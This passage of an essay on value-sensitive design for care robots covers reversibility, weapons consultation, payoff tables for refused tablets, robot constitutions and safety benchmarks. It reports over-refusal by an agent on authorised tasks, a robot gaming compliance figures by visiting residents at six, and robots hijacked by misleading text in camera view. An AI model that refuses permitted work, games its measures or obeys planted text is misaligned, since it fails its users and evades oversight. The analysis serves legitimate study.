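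The second change is to distinguish the values a design respects from those it promotes. A design respects a value if it avoids harming it, and promotes the value if it makes things better. A medicine robot that never left its cupboard would respect everyone's privacy and autonomy but do nothing for anyone's health. The distinction also helps explain what is wrong with the version that asks five times, which promotes health in a way that doesn't respect the resident's freedom to refuse. A team could decide in advance that the robot may promote health only in ways that respect that freedom.

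The third change is to continue the method for as long as people use the system, watching for unintended effects on values and redesigning when they appear. For a learning robot, this is the most important of the three changes and the easiest to do badly, because somebody has to choose what to measure. A firm that tracks how many tablets people accept would see the medicine robot improving month after month. To notice the problem, the firm would have to treat some refusals as a sign that the robot is working.

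### Values for how a system changes

Monitoring helps only if people can act on what they find. Van de Poel therefore proposes what he calls meta-values, which limit how a system may evolve rather than what it does at a given moment. His candidates include reversibility, adaptability, accountability and transparency. He wants designers to build these in as hard constraints that the system cannot change by learning.

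Reversibility is the most concrete of them. The system would store earlier versions of itself so that people could restore one if something went wrong, much as they can undo a software update. If the medicine robot started waking residents at six, the home could go back to the March version. Transparency would help staff find out why the robot had changed, so that the next version did not repeat the mistake.

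He leaves out fairness and the avoidance of harm, although few people would want a robot to abandon them. What counts as fair or harmful depends more on the setting and may change over time, so a rule that nobody could change might preserve a mistake. He would rather people handled these values in the ordinary design of each system.

Restoring an old version of the system does not undo what the newer one did, and Van de Poel does not claim that it does. The resident who spent the spring taking tablets she would have refused has still taken them. The old version may also lack useful things the newer one learned, such as how to recognise a resident who moved in last week.

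Transparency is harder to build into a robot than van de Poel's proposal implies. It is still partly a research problem, because an engineer cannot simply force a neural network to be understandable. A complete record of every change might run to billions of numbers that would mean nothing to a nurse. Reversibility, another of his meta-values, looks like something an inspector could require now, since an engineer can make a robot save a copy of itself every night and check that it has.

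He accepts that some harm will still occur, and suggests treating the introduction of AI as a social experiment that people must conduct responsibly. He also wants designers to leave room for people to intervene. How much room is a matter of degree, because some limits on users are useful. A chainsaw, for example, is better with a lock-out switch that makes the user keep both hands on it. For the care home, his approach would mean a small trial, a nurse who can stop the robot and a manager who reads the figures. Residents should also be able to opt out of the trial and stay in the home.

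### When nobody writes the behaviour

Some robots now run on large pretrained models, which learn from huge collections of text, images and recordings of robots, and can turn a camera picture and a spoken request into movements. Such a model may learn nothing after the firm installs it, but it is still hard to fit into the value hierarchy, because the hierarchy ends in requirements that engineers can build, such as the bathroom shutter. If the robot knocks before it enters a room, it does so because of patterns in data that the firm may never have seen, and no particular part of the model produces the knock.

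This does not change the top of the hierarchy, where people can still ask what privacy means in the home and what it requires. At the bottom, a design team has roughly three options.

Designers can keep some requirements out of the model. For example, a mechanical camera shutter that closes when the robot passes a beacon on the bathroom door will work whatever the model does. This is the same idea as van de Poel's hard constraints, and it suits any requirement simple enough for a switch to enforce.

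When a requirement is too subtle to handle with a switch, the team can test the robot's behaviour instead of specifying its causes. The tests would have to vary far more than those for an ordinary machine, because a robot that accepts "no, thank you" might keep insisting when the resident says "maybe later, love" or turns her face to the wall. Repeating one refusal five hundred times would show very little about how the robot responds to others.

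The team can also restrict where and when the robot operates. Car makers do this with operational design domains, which limit an automated vehicle to certain road types, weather and speeds. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) points out that these boundaries are functional rather than ethical or social, and proposes "value-aligned" domains instead. In a care home, an ordinary domain might exclude stairs and wet floors, while a value-aligned one might also exclude a bedroom where a family is saying goodbye to a dying relative. Staff could enforce that boundary with a sign on the door, so the robot wouldn't need to recognise grief.

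Robot firms often buy a model rather than train their own, so they depend on parts made by others, a problem Giesbers and colleagues also met on the farm. If the supplier replaces the model, the robot could stop respecting a value even though it has learned nothing and the firm has changed nothing. The firm should therefore insist on keeping the old model and repeat its tests before accepting a new one. Consulting residents about last year's model still helps the firm find out what they care about, but it does not show that this year's model respects it.

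### Bombs, mines and sticky notes

Researchers have also applied value-sensitive design to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making each decision. In *Value Sensitive Design Meets Participatory Value Evaluation for Autonomous Systems in Defence* (2023), Boshuijzen-van Burken, Spruit and colleagues used this approach as the basis for an ethical framework for Australian developers.

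The study began with seven interviews, followed by a two-hour online "group decision room" with 17 people, including engineers, lawyers, ethicists and former military staff. Participants wrote on virtual sticky notes under the names of fruits or animals. This kept them anonymous, so seniority should have counted for less than in an ordinary meeting. A care home could do the same, so that a nursing assistant who praises the robot in front of her manager could also criticise it anonymously.

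The participants listed threats to Australia, named autonomous systems that might help, and matched values to some of those systems. They produced 51 values in all. They kept returning to climate change as a threat, and one of the systems they discussed most was a drone that plants trees.

For an underwater vessel that deals with mines, they wanted reliability, accuracy, safety, transparency, low cost, and protection for marine life and non-combatants. For a drone that drops bombs, their values included trust, control, accountability, explainability, compliance with the laws of war, and "distinction", the legal principle that attackers must tell fighters from civilians. They also suggested requiring that the drone contact a human before it attacks and log its decisions, that a named person answer for the outcome, and that the military release videos for outsiders to review.

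Waiting for a human takes time, so human control conflicted with speed of response. The participants attributed this conflict mainly to people's distrust of what autonomous systems can do, rather than to any technical impossibility. That conclusion seems hasty, because somebody might trust the drone's aim completely and still think that a person should decide whether to kill.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also mention a choice similar to choosing the weight on a collision. A designer who prioritizes protecting her own soldiers will want the system to miss as few enemies as possible, while one who prioritizes the law will accept more missed targets to avoid attacking people who are not targets.

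The next step was participatory value evaluation, a technique from economics that asks ordinary citizens to act as decision-makers. They see the options and their effects, choose within a limit and explain their choices. Earlier projects used it on questions such as flood protection and COVID-19 measures. In this version, people use sliders or pick features to design the mine vessel and the bomb-dropping drone, while a meter turns from green to red as they exceed a fictional budget. By March 2023 the researchers had designed the exercise but were waiting for ethical approval to run it.

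The values that emerged are useful as prompts, but they are weak evidence of what Australians want. The researchers gave participants a list of example values from the literature, and they acknowledge that this partly explains why some results resemble existing principles for AI. Their interviews suggested that people over 60 should take an active part, but the group session included only one person over 60. Restrictions from the university's ethics committee excluded serving members of the armed forces.

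A more serious omission is the people who live near the targets. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues name citizens of hostile nations as affected stakeholders, and the procedure they used to choose stakeholders gives priority to those affected. Yet the interviews were with people in Australia, and the citizens' exercise is for Australian residents. "Representatives of the international community" took part, but they are a poor substitute for the people who live near a target.

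### Does consultation make a weapon respectable?

Critics can object that all this lends legitimacy to machines that should not exist. A government that wants a bomb-dropping drone could point to 51 values, a careful consultation and a set of sliders, and people might think the drone is ethical. The project's aims give the objection some force, because the researchers hope that aligning values will help the military to adopt the systems and increase public support, as well as improve the systems ethically. The Australian government funded the work through a defence research centre.

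In its favour, a log, a named commander and a human who must confirm each attack could save lives if the military is going to have the drone anyway. If everyone who worries about civilians refuses to take part, the remaining designers will probably worry less about civilians. Participants were also free to voice their doubts, and many said they distrusted such systems.

This is a good defence of improving the drone, but it does not answer the charge about legitimacy. An excellent safety catch does not make a poison-gas shell legitimate. Asking people which features a drone should have assumes there will be one, so their answers cannot show that they approve of having it. Even somebody who wants every such weapon banned could sensibly move the slider towards "protect civilians".

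A team that uses value dams could include "build the drone" among the options that strong objections can remove. The team would have to consult people before the money is spent, include those who might live where the drone flies, and work for a client willing to accept a refusal. Defence ministries may not often be willing. Whether the law should forbid some of these weapons is a separate question, but a government should not cite a consultation as consent unless it could have ended in a refusal.

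## How could a robot respond to human values while it acts?

A design team does most of its consulting before the robot interacts with the people it will affect. A value-responsive robot also has to detect which values are at stake during those interactions and change what it does in response. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Misselhorn (2022) compares machines with this ability to a chess program, which registers the positions of the pieces, works out the legal moves and calculates the most promising one.

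Comparing a care robot to a chess program makes the robot's task look easier than it is. A chess program has the position of every piece and a rule that determines who has won, while a care robot has to work out what kind of situation it is in when a resident pushes away a cup. It must notice that something is at stake, interpret it in context, weigh any conflicting values, and then either act or hand the decision to a person.

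### Four steps

Robots can fail to notice harm in ordinary situations. Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, imagines a robot vacuum that suddenly starts to move while a cat is sitting on it. The frightened cat jumps off and sprains its ankle. He also imagines a warehouse robot that detects a worker nearby and stops abruptly for safety, causing the worker, who was about to dash past, to run into it. Neither robot detects that it has caused harm, so neither can learn to avoid doing it again.

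Many safeguards look for dangerous instructions and block them. According to *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), they struggle when the instruction is harmless but danger arises while the robot is acting. For example, "Leave the pills on the table" is a harmless instruction until a visitor's toddler reaches for them. If the robot only stopped moving, the pills would still be within the toddler's reach.

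To interpret what it has noticed, the robot must sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, a difficulty philosophers call the frame problem. What the resident had for breakfast is irrelevant to most refusals, but it matters a great deal if she has eaten nothing and these tablets make her sick on an empty stomach. Almost any fact could matter in some case, so nobody can list them all. Misselhorn sees this as a challenge for rule-based machines, not proof that they cannot work, because a robot can manage with a partial set of moral rules. That seems right for a care home, where the robot has only a few tasks.

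Values can conflict even in simple tasks. Misselhorn asks how often and how obtrusively a care system should remind a resident to take her medicine, and how long it should wait before telling her relatives that she has not moved. The answers depend on the resident's health, autonomy and privacy, and on her relatives' worries. Misselhorn warns against treating these questions as only a matter of safety, because a robot that put avoiding health risks above everything else would leave the resident very little autonomy.

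Finally, the robot acts or passes the decision on. Dignum, Dignum and colleagues (2018), in *Design for Values for Social Robot Architectures*, suggest that a robot that cannot decide should pass a "responsibility token" to its user, with enough information to explain why it has stopped. For example, a nurse can respond better to a patient's refusal if the robot also reports that the patient said the white tablet was new.

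Sometimes no person is available to make the decision. In one of Scheutz's cases, a robot is allowed to give medicine only after consulting a remote supervisor. The man it looks after wakes in excruciating pain and asks for a painkiller that would do him no harm, but the wireless connection is down. The robot can either break the rule or leave him in pain. The firm could have authorised one dose in advance for when the connection fails, but it would not think of every such case.

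Scheutz shows that adding a rule for each problem soon creates new problems. Suppose engineers give a robot a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so they forbid that too. It may then face a situation in which every option is forbidden. The engineers could tell it to pick the option that scores best by its usual measure, but if that measure is speed or battery life, the best-scoring option may be the cruellest. The robot needs a way to compare options that takes values into account, and researchers have proposed several.

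### Scoring actions against duties

The computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the roboticist Vincent Berenz designed an eldercare robot that scores each available action against a set of duties, such as preventing harm and respecting a person's autonomy. An action gets a positive score for each duty it satisfies and a negative score for each duty it violates. To determine how the duties trade off, a learning program looks for a principle that reproduces ethicists' judgements of example cases.

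To see how the learning works, suppose the robot can accept a refusal or ask once more, and scores both options on health and autonomy. Asking again reduces the resident's autonomy somewhat (−2) whatever she is refusing. It helps her health a little if she is refusing a vitamin (+1) and a lot if she is refusing a heart tablet (+4). The ethicists say the robot should accept her refusal of the vitamin but ask again about the heart tablet.

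The learning program might produce the rule that the robot should ask again whenever the gain to health is at least 3. But thresholds of 2 and 4 fit the two judgements equally well. If she refuses a painkiller that scores +3, a robot with a threshold of 3 will ask again and one with a threshold of 4 will not, so the ethicists would have to judge that case too.

The Andersons had earlier applied the same approach to patients who refuse treatment. Misselhorn describes the resulting system, MedEthEx, as a learning program in medical ethics. It learned that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and the refusal would either cause some harm or mean losing a great benefit.

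People can read a principle like this and argue with it, which is a considerable advantage. Misselhorn thinks that machines that learn morality entirely from data are so hard to predict and explain that they should stay in the laboratory. She is more hopeful about hybrid designs, which start from fixed values and learn how to apply them, though she says they are still at an early stage. The Andersons' approach is a hybrid of this kind.

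The weak point is the scoring, because the MedEthEx principle depends on whether a decision is fully autonomous, and the robot's software has to judge that. If the software scores a confused woman's refusal as autonomous, the robot will apply a sound principle and leave her without her heart tablet.

The choice of judges also matters. In Zhong and Schmiedel's nursing home, residents and staff wanted different things from the robot after a refusal. Residents might reject a principle that ethicists agree on.

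### Choosing a plan to suit the person

A robot usually has several plans for the same task. Dignum and colleagues point out that the programmer often chooses among them in advance, by listing the plans in order in a file or by telling the robot to save time or energy. This works for a machine with one job but badly for a companion robot, which has many unrelated tasks that may call for different criteria.

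One proposal is that a care robot should choose how to act according to the resident's values, including her privacy and freedom of choice, while following the doctor's care plan. The robot might remind her to take her tablets by speaking, buzzing a wristband or sending a nurse, and its software would record which values each option serves and which it harms. If a visitor is in the room, the robot would buzz the wristband of a resident who cares most about privacy, but speak to one who hates gadgets and doesn't mind the visitor hearing.

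Norms limit what users can decide according to their values. In an example from Dignum and colleagues, a customer should be free to decide whether to order a pizza but not how much to pay for it. Similarly, a resident might choose whether and when to take her tablets, but she could not have the robot bring her a double dose.

Dignum and colleagues describe this as initial work. They set out what such a robot would need and cite a planning architecture for a caretaker robot of this kind, but they report no trial with residents. Their proposal is therefore weak evidence that the robot would choose well, though it does show that the user's values can influence the robot's choice of plan as well as its design.

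A robot that works this way can only choose among the plans it has. If it has no plan for tablets that look wrong, it will deliver somebody else's medicine in the most private way available. The ranking it uses may also be out of date. The resident may have ranked her values in March, when she felt well, and care much less about privacy now that she keeps falling.

The hardest part is deciding whether an old person's health should take priority over her free choice. Dignum and colleagues say that the robot should be able to reason about this, but they do not say what it should conclude. Misselhorn mentions an old person who asks a service robot for another glass of wine or a pizza every day. A robot that ranks health first would refuse to fetch it. Her family could let her override the robot, but then ranking health first would have no effect.

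Dignum and colleagues note that people can arrange the surroundings so that the robot never faces a moral choice, as with the fence around the welding arm. This is sometimes the easier solution. For example, a locked drawer that releases only this morning's tablets prevents a double dose without any reasoning about values.

### Learning what somebody wants

If people find it hard to state or rank their values, a robot could try to learn them from what people choose and do. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method for language models. People choose the response they prefer from each pair, and a second model learns to predict their preferences. Training then rewards the language model for responses that the second model scores highly. Researchers have also used similar methods for driving and for robots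 that handle objects. For example, residents could watch two ways of offering a cup and pick the one they like.

A robot can also learn from a single person while it is dealing with her. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which tells one how far to change a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest when stated in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true ÷ chance of it if the belief is false)

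Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this kind of learning as a game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. "Inverse" means that the robot works backwards from behaviour to the goals behind it. A person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person knows at the start what the payoff depends on, so the robot has to find out what she wants while helping her.

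In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who acts as if it were not there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the person can sometimes do better by teaching the robot. For example, a resident who normally takes her tablets in one quick gulp could slow down to show the robot that she wants the water first. The robot may also do better to ask her what she wants than to guess.

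### A refused tablet, in numbers

The numbers in the following example are invented. A resident refuses her tablets. The robot's software assigns a probability of 0.8 that she has considered her decision and 0.2 that she is confused. The robot can leave, insist or call a nurse, and somebody has given each action a payoff in each case.

| Action | Payoff if considered | Payoff if confused | Expected value at 0.8 | Expected value at 0.95 |
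|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | +1 | −10 | −1.2 | 0.45 |
| Insist | −5 | +4 | −3.2 | −4.55 |
| Call a nurse | −1 | +3 | −0.2 | −0.8 |

To get an expected value, the robot multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. For leaving, this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2. Calling a nurse has the highest expected value, so the robot starts to call one. The resident has probably thought about her decision, but the robot calls anyway because leaving would be so bad if she had not.

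Then she says that the tablets make her dizzy and she has talked it over with her daughter. Suppose that 57 in 100 residents with a considered refusal would give a reason like this, compared with 12 in 100 who were confused. Her reason is then 4.75 times as likely if her refusal is considered, so the odds that it is considered rise from 4:1 to 19:1, a probability of 0.95. Leaving now has the highest value, so the robot cancels the call and goes.

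The robot would have done better to ask her why before calling the nurse. On these numbers, she would give a reason 48 per cent of the time, and the robot would then leave, which is worth 0.45. If she gave no reason, the chance that she had thought her refusal through would fall to about 0.66, and the robot would call the nurse, which is then worth about 0.35. Asking first is therefore worth about 0.4 on average, compared with −0.2 for calling straight away, so the robot should ask as long as the question's annoyance to the resident is less than 0.6 of a point. If its software treated her wishes as certain, the robot would have no reason to ask.

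### Who chose −10?

The robot called the nurse because somebody had entered −10 for leaving a confused resident without her tablets. If the figure had been −4, leaving would have been worth 0 at the start, and the robot would have left without asking or calling. Neither figure is obviously wrong. The right one depends on what the tablets are for, how many she has already missed and how soon somebody will look in on her. Choosing the weight on a collision in the crosswalk study raised the same problem.

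The manager might also want the robot to take account of the nurse's time. If he subtracts one point for each call, calling and leaving are both worth −1.2. If he subtracts any more than that, the robot will leave a resident who has a one in five chance of being confused. Scheutz discusses a similar problem with a robot that finds a badly injured person. It may carry her to hospital or only call for help, depending on how much weight its designers give to saving energy. Saving energy should not decide what the robot does, but it can when the robot adds all the penalties together.

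Scheutz doubts that suitable numbers for all the harms and benefits will be available in situations like these, or that a robot could get them in time. People don't have these numbers either. He thinks they reason with obligations, duties and norms, feel empathy, and can later justify having broken a rule. This is a good reason not to expect precise answers from the calculation, but a weaker reason to abandon it, since even a rough table of payoffs lets a nurse or relative see what the firm assumed.

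Besides the payoffs, this approach assumes that the robot can recognise a reason when it hears one. A resident refusing medication might say "They make me dizzy" or "My mother told me not to take them." Both are grammatical explanations, but if the resident is ninety-three, the second may be a sign of confusion. A resident may also just shake her head without giving a reason, even if she has thought about the decision for weeks.

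Mistakes in recognition can change what the robot should do. Suppose its software also detects a reason in 40 per cent of the refusals that contain none. It is then only 1.57 times as likely to detect a reason in a considered refusal as in one that is not considered, which makes calling the nurse slightly better than leaving the room. If the firm has never measured this error, it will keep the figure at 4.75, and the robot will leave when it should call the nurse.

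A worse problem is that there may be more than two possibilities, and Bayes' rule can only shift probability between the ones the software already includes. For example, the resident may refuse because she has noticed that the tablets belong to somebody else. When she says so, the software counts this as a reason, raises the probability that her refusal is considered, and sends the robot away. She avoids taking the wrong tablets, but the robot still has them and may take hers to the next room.

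Learning from behaviour over a longer period can also mislead a robot. The robot that learned to offer tablets at six in the morning could take residents' sleepy compliance as a sign that they like early mornings.

### Rules written in English

In 2009, roboticists who were asked about building Asimov's three laws into a robot replied that the laws "are in English", which nobody knew how to program. Language models have changed this. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a language model a "robot constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, before each request.

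They did not want to write the rules by hand, because a few people at a desk would miss too many situations. Their software produces the rules in several stages:

- It takes a real picture from a home or office, and a model suggests an addition that could lead to trouble, such as a small child next to the robot. An image generator then adds it.
- The model writes several contexts for the new picture, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. Grasping a chainsaw to cut up a table may be fine for a demolition robot but not for a butler clearing the plates.
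- It writes rules that would prevent the bad instructions.
- Other software combines the rules into a constitution. The most successful version goes through them one by one, and adds a rule only if it covers something new and does not create an ethical conflict.

The software can also amend the rules. A model generates a case in which a rule gives the wrong result, proposes a change to fix it, and repeats this until it finds no more cases. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which might stop it from performing life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm, which allows the surgery but leaves more to the robot's judgement. Sermanet and colleagues found that the rules tended to become general and wordy after ten rounds of amendment.

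Given a scene and a proposed instruction, the model checks whether the instruction breaks a rule in the constitution. In one example, a robot cook is told to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The model identifies a fire hazard, cites the relevant rule and suggests turning off the stove first.

Sermanet and colleagues tested this with the ASIMOV benchmark, a collection of pictures and written scenes with instructions that people have labelled as desirable or undesirable. Some scenes come from American hospital reports of injuries. With the best generated constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3 per cent of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or with none. Amending one constitution raised its score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

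These are useful gains, but a model that scores 84.3 per cent still disagrees with people on about one instruction in six. Long, detailed constitutions held up better than short ones when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad. Short ones depend more on the model already tending to behave well.

The care robot would still have to weigh its rules against each other. One of the generated constitutions requires the robot to put people's safety and well-being first, and also to obtain consent before it does anything. Both rules are clear, but they conflict when a resident refuses a heart tablet, and the model has to choose between them in a way nobody wrote down.

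Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review a robot's constitution before using it and should have the final say. They do not recommend a single constitution for all robots. A factory may want its robots to freeze whenever somebody comes near, but that rule would make a hospital robot useless. A care home could therefore add a rule that robots must respect a resident's settled refusal, and anybody who disagreed could point to the specific rule.

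Written rules also need protection. According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), researchers have hijacked robots by putting misleading text where the robots' cameras would see it. A robot might read a sign on a bedroom wall and wrongly conclude that the nurse has already approved the tablets. Sermanet and colleagues proposed a separate "safety brain" to check every instruction before it reached the robot's body, but did not build it.

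### How well do models recognise danger?

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), also from Google DeepMind, introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the benchmark. It has 319 written scenes, 287 short videos and 164 pictures with rules about what a particular robot can do. One written scene comes from a real hospital report about a three-year-old who had a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

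In tests of the leading models of September 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, the models did best at recognising dangers described in writing. They did much worse when they had to connect visual information with the limits of a robot's body.

| Task | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct on average for the three models above |
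| Say whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct on average for the same models |
| Judge whether an action is safe | 74% correct for the best models |
| Judge how bad the injury would be after the action | 66% correct for the best models |
| Point only to objects that the robot can safely handle | Models broke the robot's rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were also worse at recognising risks on video than in writing, with a gap of 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5. When Jindal and colleagues asked for the last moment when somebody could have prevented an injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. An error of that size may not matter when a resident is slowly sliding out of a chair, but it does when a child is about to swallow a pill.

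Newer models do better on similar tests. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that plans a robot's steps and passes the movements to other software. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume only when the area is clear.

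Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists Google's own safety scores for it. ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning.)

| Model | Following safety instructions | Detecting people within a metre |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.4% | 83.4% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2% | 51.1% |

Google tested its own product, and Utomo's account is second-hand and appeared on the blog of a company that sells AI agents. The instruction test resembles the one on which the 2025 models did badly, but it may not be the same test, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable. Even so, the difference between the two Gemini models is large. Utomo says that ER 1.6 came out only in April 2026, so a firm that bought the newest robotics model that spring would have had one that followed safety instructions less than half the time.

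Both tests concern physical safety, so a robot could pass them and still announce the name of a resident's drug in front of her visitors. The method behind ASIMOV-2.0 also tends to remove questions on which values conflict. Five people labelled each written scene and each video, and Jindal and colleagues discarded those on which the labellers disagreed too much. This is sensible when one wants a clear right answer, but the remaining questions cover dangers that most people recognise. A scene in which a competent woman refuses her heart tablet might well have been discarded.

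Common sense about safety may not be enough in a care home. *From bits to atoms* (2026) concludes from a survey of tests that robots in specialised settings also need knowledge of those settings. Most people would see no danger in a glass of water, but a resident who has trouble swallowing may choke on it.

Robots can also do harm while completing a task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a study of simulated robots that completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks but were unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of attempts. In simulated kitchen tasks, robots broke at least one safety rule in 38 to 56 per cent of successful attempts. A firm that counted only how many tablets its robots delivered would miss such failures.

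### How often should it call a nurse?

With ER 2, Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for the last of the four steps. Parada says it measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. Her announcement gives no scores. *ARC* (2026) calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour without certifying the whole system or settling what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A model might be right to ask for help in a home where the only nurse on duty is two floors away and cannot hear it.

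A robot can ask too often as well as too rarely. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested software agents, which have no body, on tasks that looked routine but lacked authorisation and on tasks that looked risky but had it. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5 per cent of the unauthorised tasks but completed only 28.7 per cent of the authorised ones. A medicine robot that behaved this way would rarely do anything seriously wrong, but it would leave nurses to do most of the medicine round.

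In the example of the refused tablet, suppose the robot offers medicine to a home's 30 residents three times a day, and they refuse one offer in ten. A robot that called a nurse after every refusal would interrupt her nine times a day. One that first asked for a reason would call her about five times and leave the other residents alone.

But some confused residents would give the robot a convincing reason to leave. Of the 126 refusals in a fortnight, about 25 would come from confused residents, and the robot would leave after about three of those. A manager who had accepted the −10 without much thought might not accept three missed heart tablets a fortnight, even though the robot's choices follow from the same table.

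The home could reduce this harm without improving the robot's judgement. The robot could leave when it calculates that leaving is better, then give the nurse a list of every refusal, in the resident's own words, at the end of each round. She could read the list in a minute or two and go back to anyone whose reason sounded wrong.

In the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind currently tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, and gives healthcare as its first example. A firm could still build the medicine robot without them, using a fixed routine, a locked drawer and a button that calls the nurse.

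## Do machines lack the interpersonal skills this requires?

One morning the care-home resident pushes the cup of tablets away and says "Leave it, love", more quietly than usual. A good nurse would hear the difference, sit down, and perhaps say nothing about the tablets for a minute. Many people doubt that a robot could do this, and some conclude that robots cannot respond to human values at all. Their argument runs as follows:

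1. Responding to people's values takes interpersonal skills.
2. Machines lack those skills.
3. So machines cannot be value-responsive.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but both are vague. The first leaves unclear which skills are meant and which tasks need them. The second could refer to existing machines or to any machine people could ever build, and test results are evidence mainly about existing ones.

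"Interpersonal skills" covers several abilities, and the resident's nurse may use at least five of them in a morning:

- She reads emotion when she hears that the resident is upset.
- She takes another person's perspective when she works out that the resident believes the tablets belong to somebody else, although they do not.
- She knows what a situation calls for, so she leaves the subject alone while the other residents are at the breakfast table.
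- She shows tact when she asks about a laxative without naming it in front of a visitor.
- She repairs a misunderstanding when she fetches a blanket, sees from the resident's face that "I'm cold" meant "shut the window", and shuts it.

People can have some of these skills without the others. Someone may see at once that a remark has hurt but not know how to put it right. Having the skills does not make anyone responsive to values either, since a con man may have all five. Similarly, the medicine robot learned to arrive at six in the morning, when sleepy residents rarely refuse, but this knowledge of people did not benefit the residents.

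### Which robots need these skills?

A robot that carries crates around a warehouse has to take workers' safety into account. When a worker steps into the aisle, the robot has to predict where she will be in two seconds and slow down smoothly, because an abrupt stop can also cause a collision, as in Scheutz's example. It may need to recognize that she is facing away and hasn't seen it. It can do both using her position, her speed and the direction of her head. Her emotions usually make no difference to what the robot should do.

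A care robot needs interpersonal skills for only some of its tasks. It can use a barcode reader to check the label on a cup of tablets against the resident's record, in case they are somebody else's. To protect her privacy when her daughter visits, it can use a decent camera to detect a second person in the room. But it needs interpersonal skills to distinguish a considered refusal from a frightened or confused one, because the resident may use the same words in each case.

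The robot can also rely on other people's skills. A porter who is bad with people is still useful on a ward if he fetches a nurse whenever a patient seems unhappy. A robot with no interpersonal skills could call a nurse after every refusal, and a more skilful one could call less often. So the first premise is true of some values in some tasks, and in those tasks the robot's skill determines how much it can do without human help.

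### Stories about other minds

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to track what other people think, want and intend. In 2023, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave three language models five written tests of this ability (*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, 2024). The tests covered false beliefs, hints, irony, faux pas, and "strange stories" about things like misdirection. Each model took each test 15 times, and about 50 people took each one for comparison. Including the follow-up experiments, 1,907 people took part.

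GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, scored higher than people on tests of hints, irony and strange stories. The models and almost all the people got full marks on false beliefs. GPT-4 did worse than people only on faux pas.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The correct answer to whether Lisa knew the curtains were new is no. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would be hurt, but it usually added that the story did not make clear what Lisa knew. When Strachan and colleagues instead asked whether it was *more likely* that she knew or that she did not, GPT-4 got every story right. It could evidently infer what the characters knew but did not state it as fact, which the researchers attributed to training meant to stop the model from making claims without evidence.

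Declining to judge whether someone minded a remark is harmless in an essay but awkward for a robot at a person's bedside. After saying something hurtful, the robot has to either apologise or carry on, even if it is unclear whether the person minded.

Meta's LLaMA2-70B was otherwise the weakest of the three models, but it scored almost perfectly on the faux pas test. Strachan and colleagues doubted this result, so they wrote new stories, including some in which nobody had said anything wrong. LLaMA2-70B answered that somebody had been offensive in every one of them. A care robot that always apologised, whether or not it had offended anyone, would pass many tests of tact in the same way.

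To check whether the models had memorised published tests, the researchers wrote new items with the same logic, and GPT-4 did about as well on them. Earlier studies had found that small changes to a false-belief story, such as making the box transparent, cause GPT models to fail. Strachan and colleagues found this too, but when they gave the changed stories to 757 people, the people also failed on half of the changes. Failing on a changed story is therefore poor evidence that a machine has no theory of mind.

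They do point out that the comparison favors the machines in one respect. A person finds a false-belief story hard because she has to set aside what she knows about where the object is. A language model, unlike a robot, has no body or viewpoint of its own in the scene, so it may have nothing to set aside.

### Choosing the kind reply

Interpersonal skill requires knowing how to respond to somebody's feelings as well as knowing what they are. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, used five tests that also cover how to respond. In one question, a man starts a job where nobody is friendly, and the test-taker picks the most effective of four things he could do. Six models took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. They averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people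 in the studies that originally validated the tests, many of whom were undergraduates.

That is a large gap, and it counts heavily against the second premise if the premise is about knowledge. But the scores depend on which answers the tests count as correct. On the test about handling other people's emotions at work, people scored 45 per cent and the models 75. One question concerns a colleague who has lost his job and starts crying ten minutes before your next meeting. The options include listening until he calms down, at the risk of being late, and cancelling the meeting to take him for coffee. A theory of conflict management determines the correct answer. Perhaps most people handle crying colleagues badly, but some of those who got it "wrong" may have had good reasons to disagree with the theory. A model trained on many psychology textbooks also has an advantage on the test that might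 not help it in a care home.

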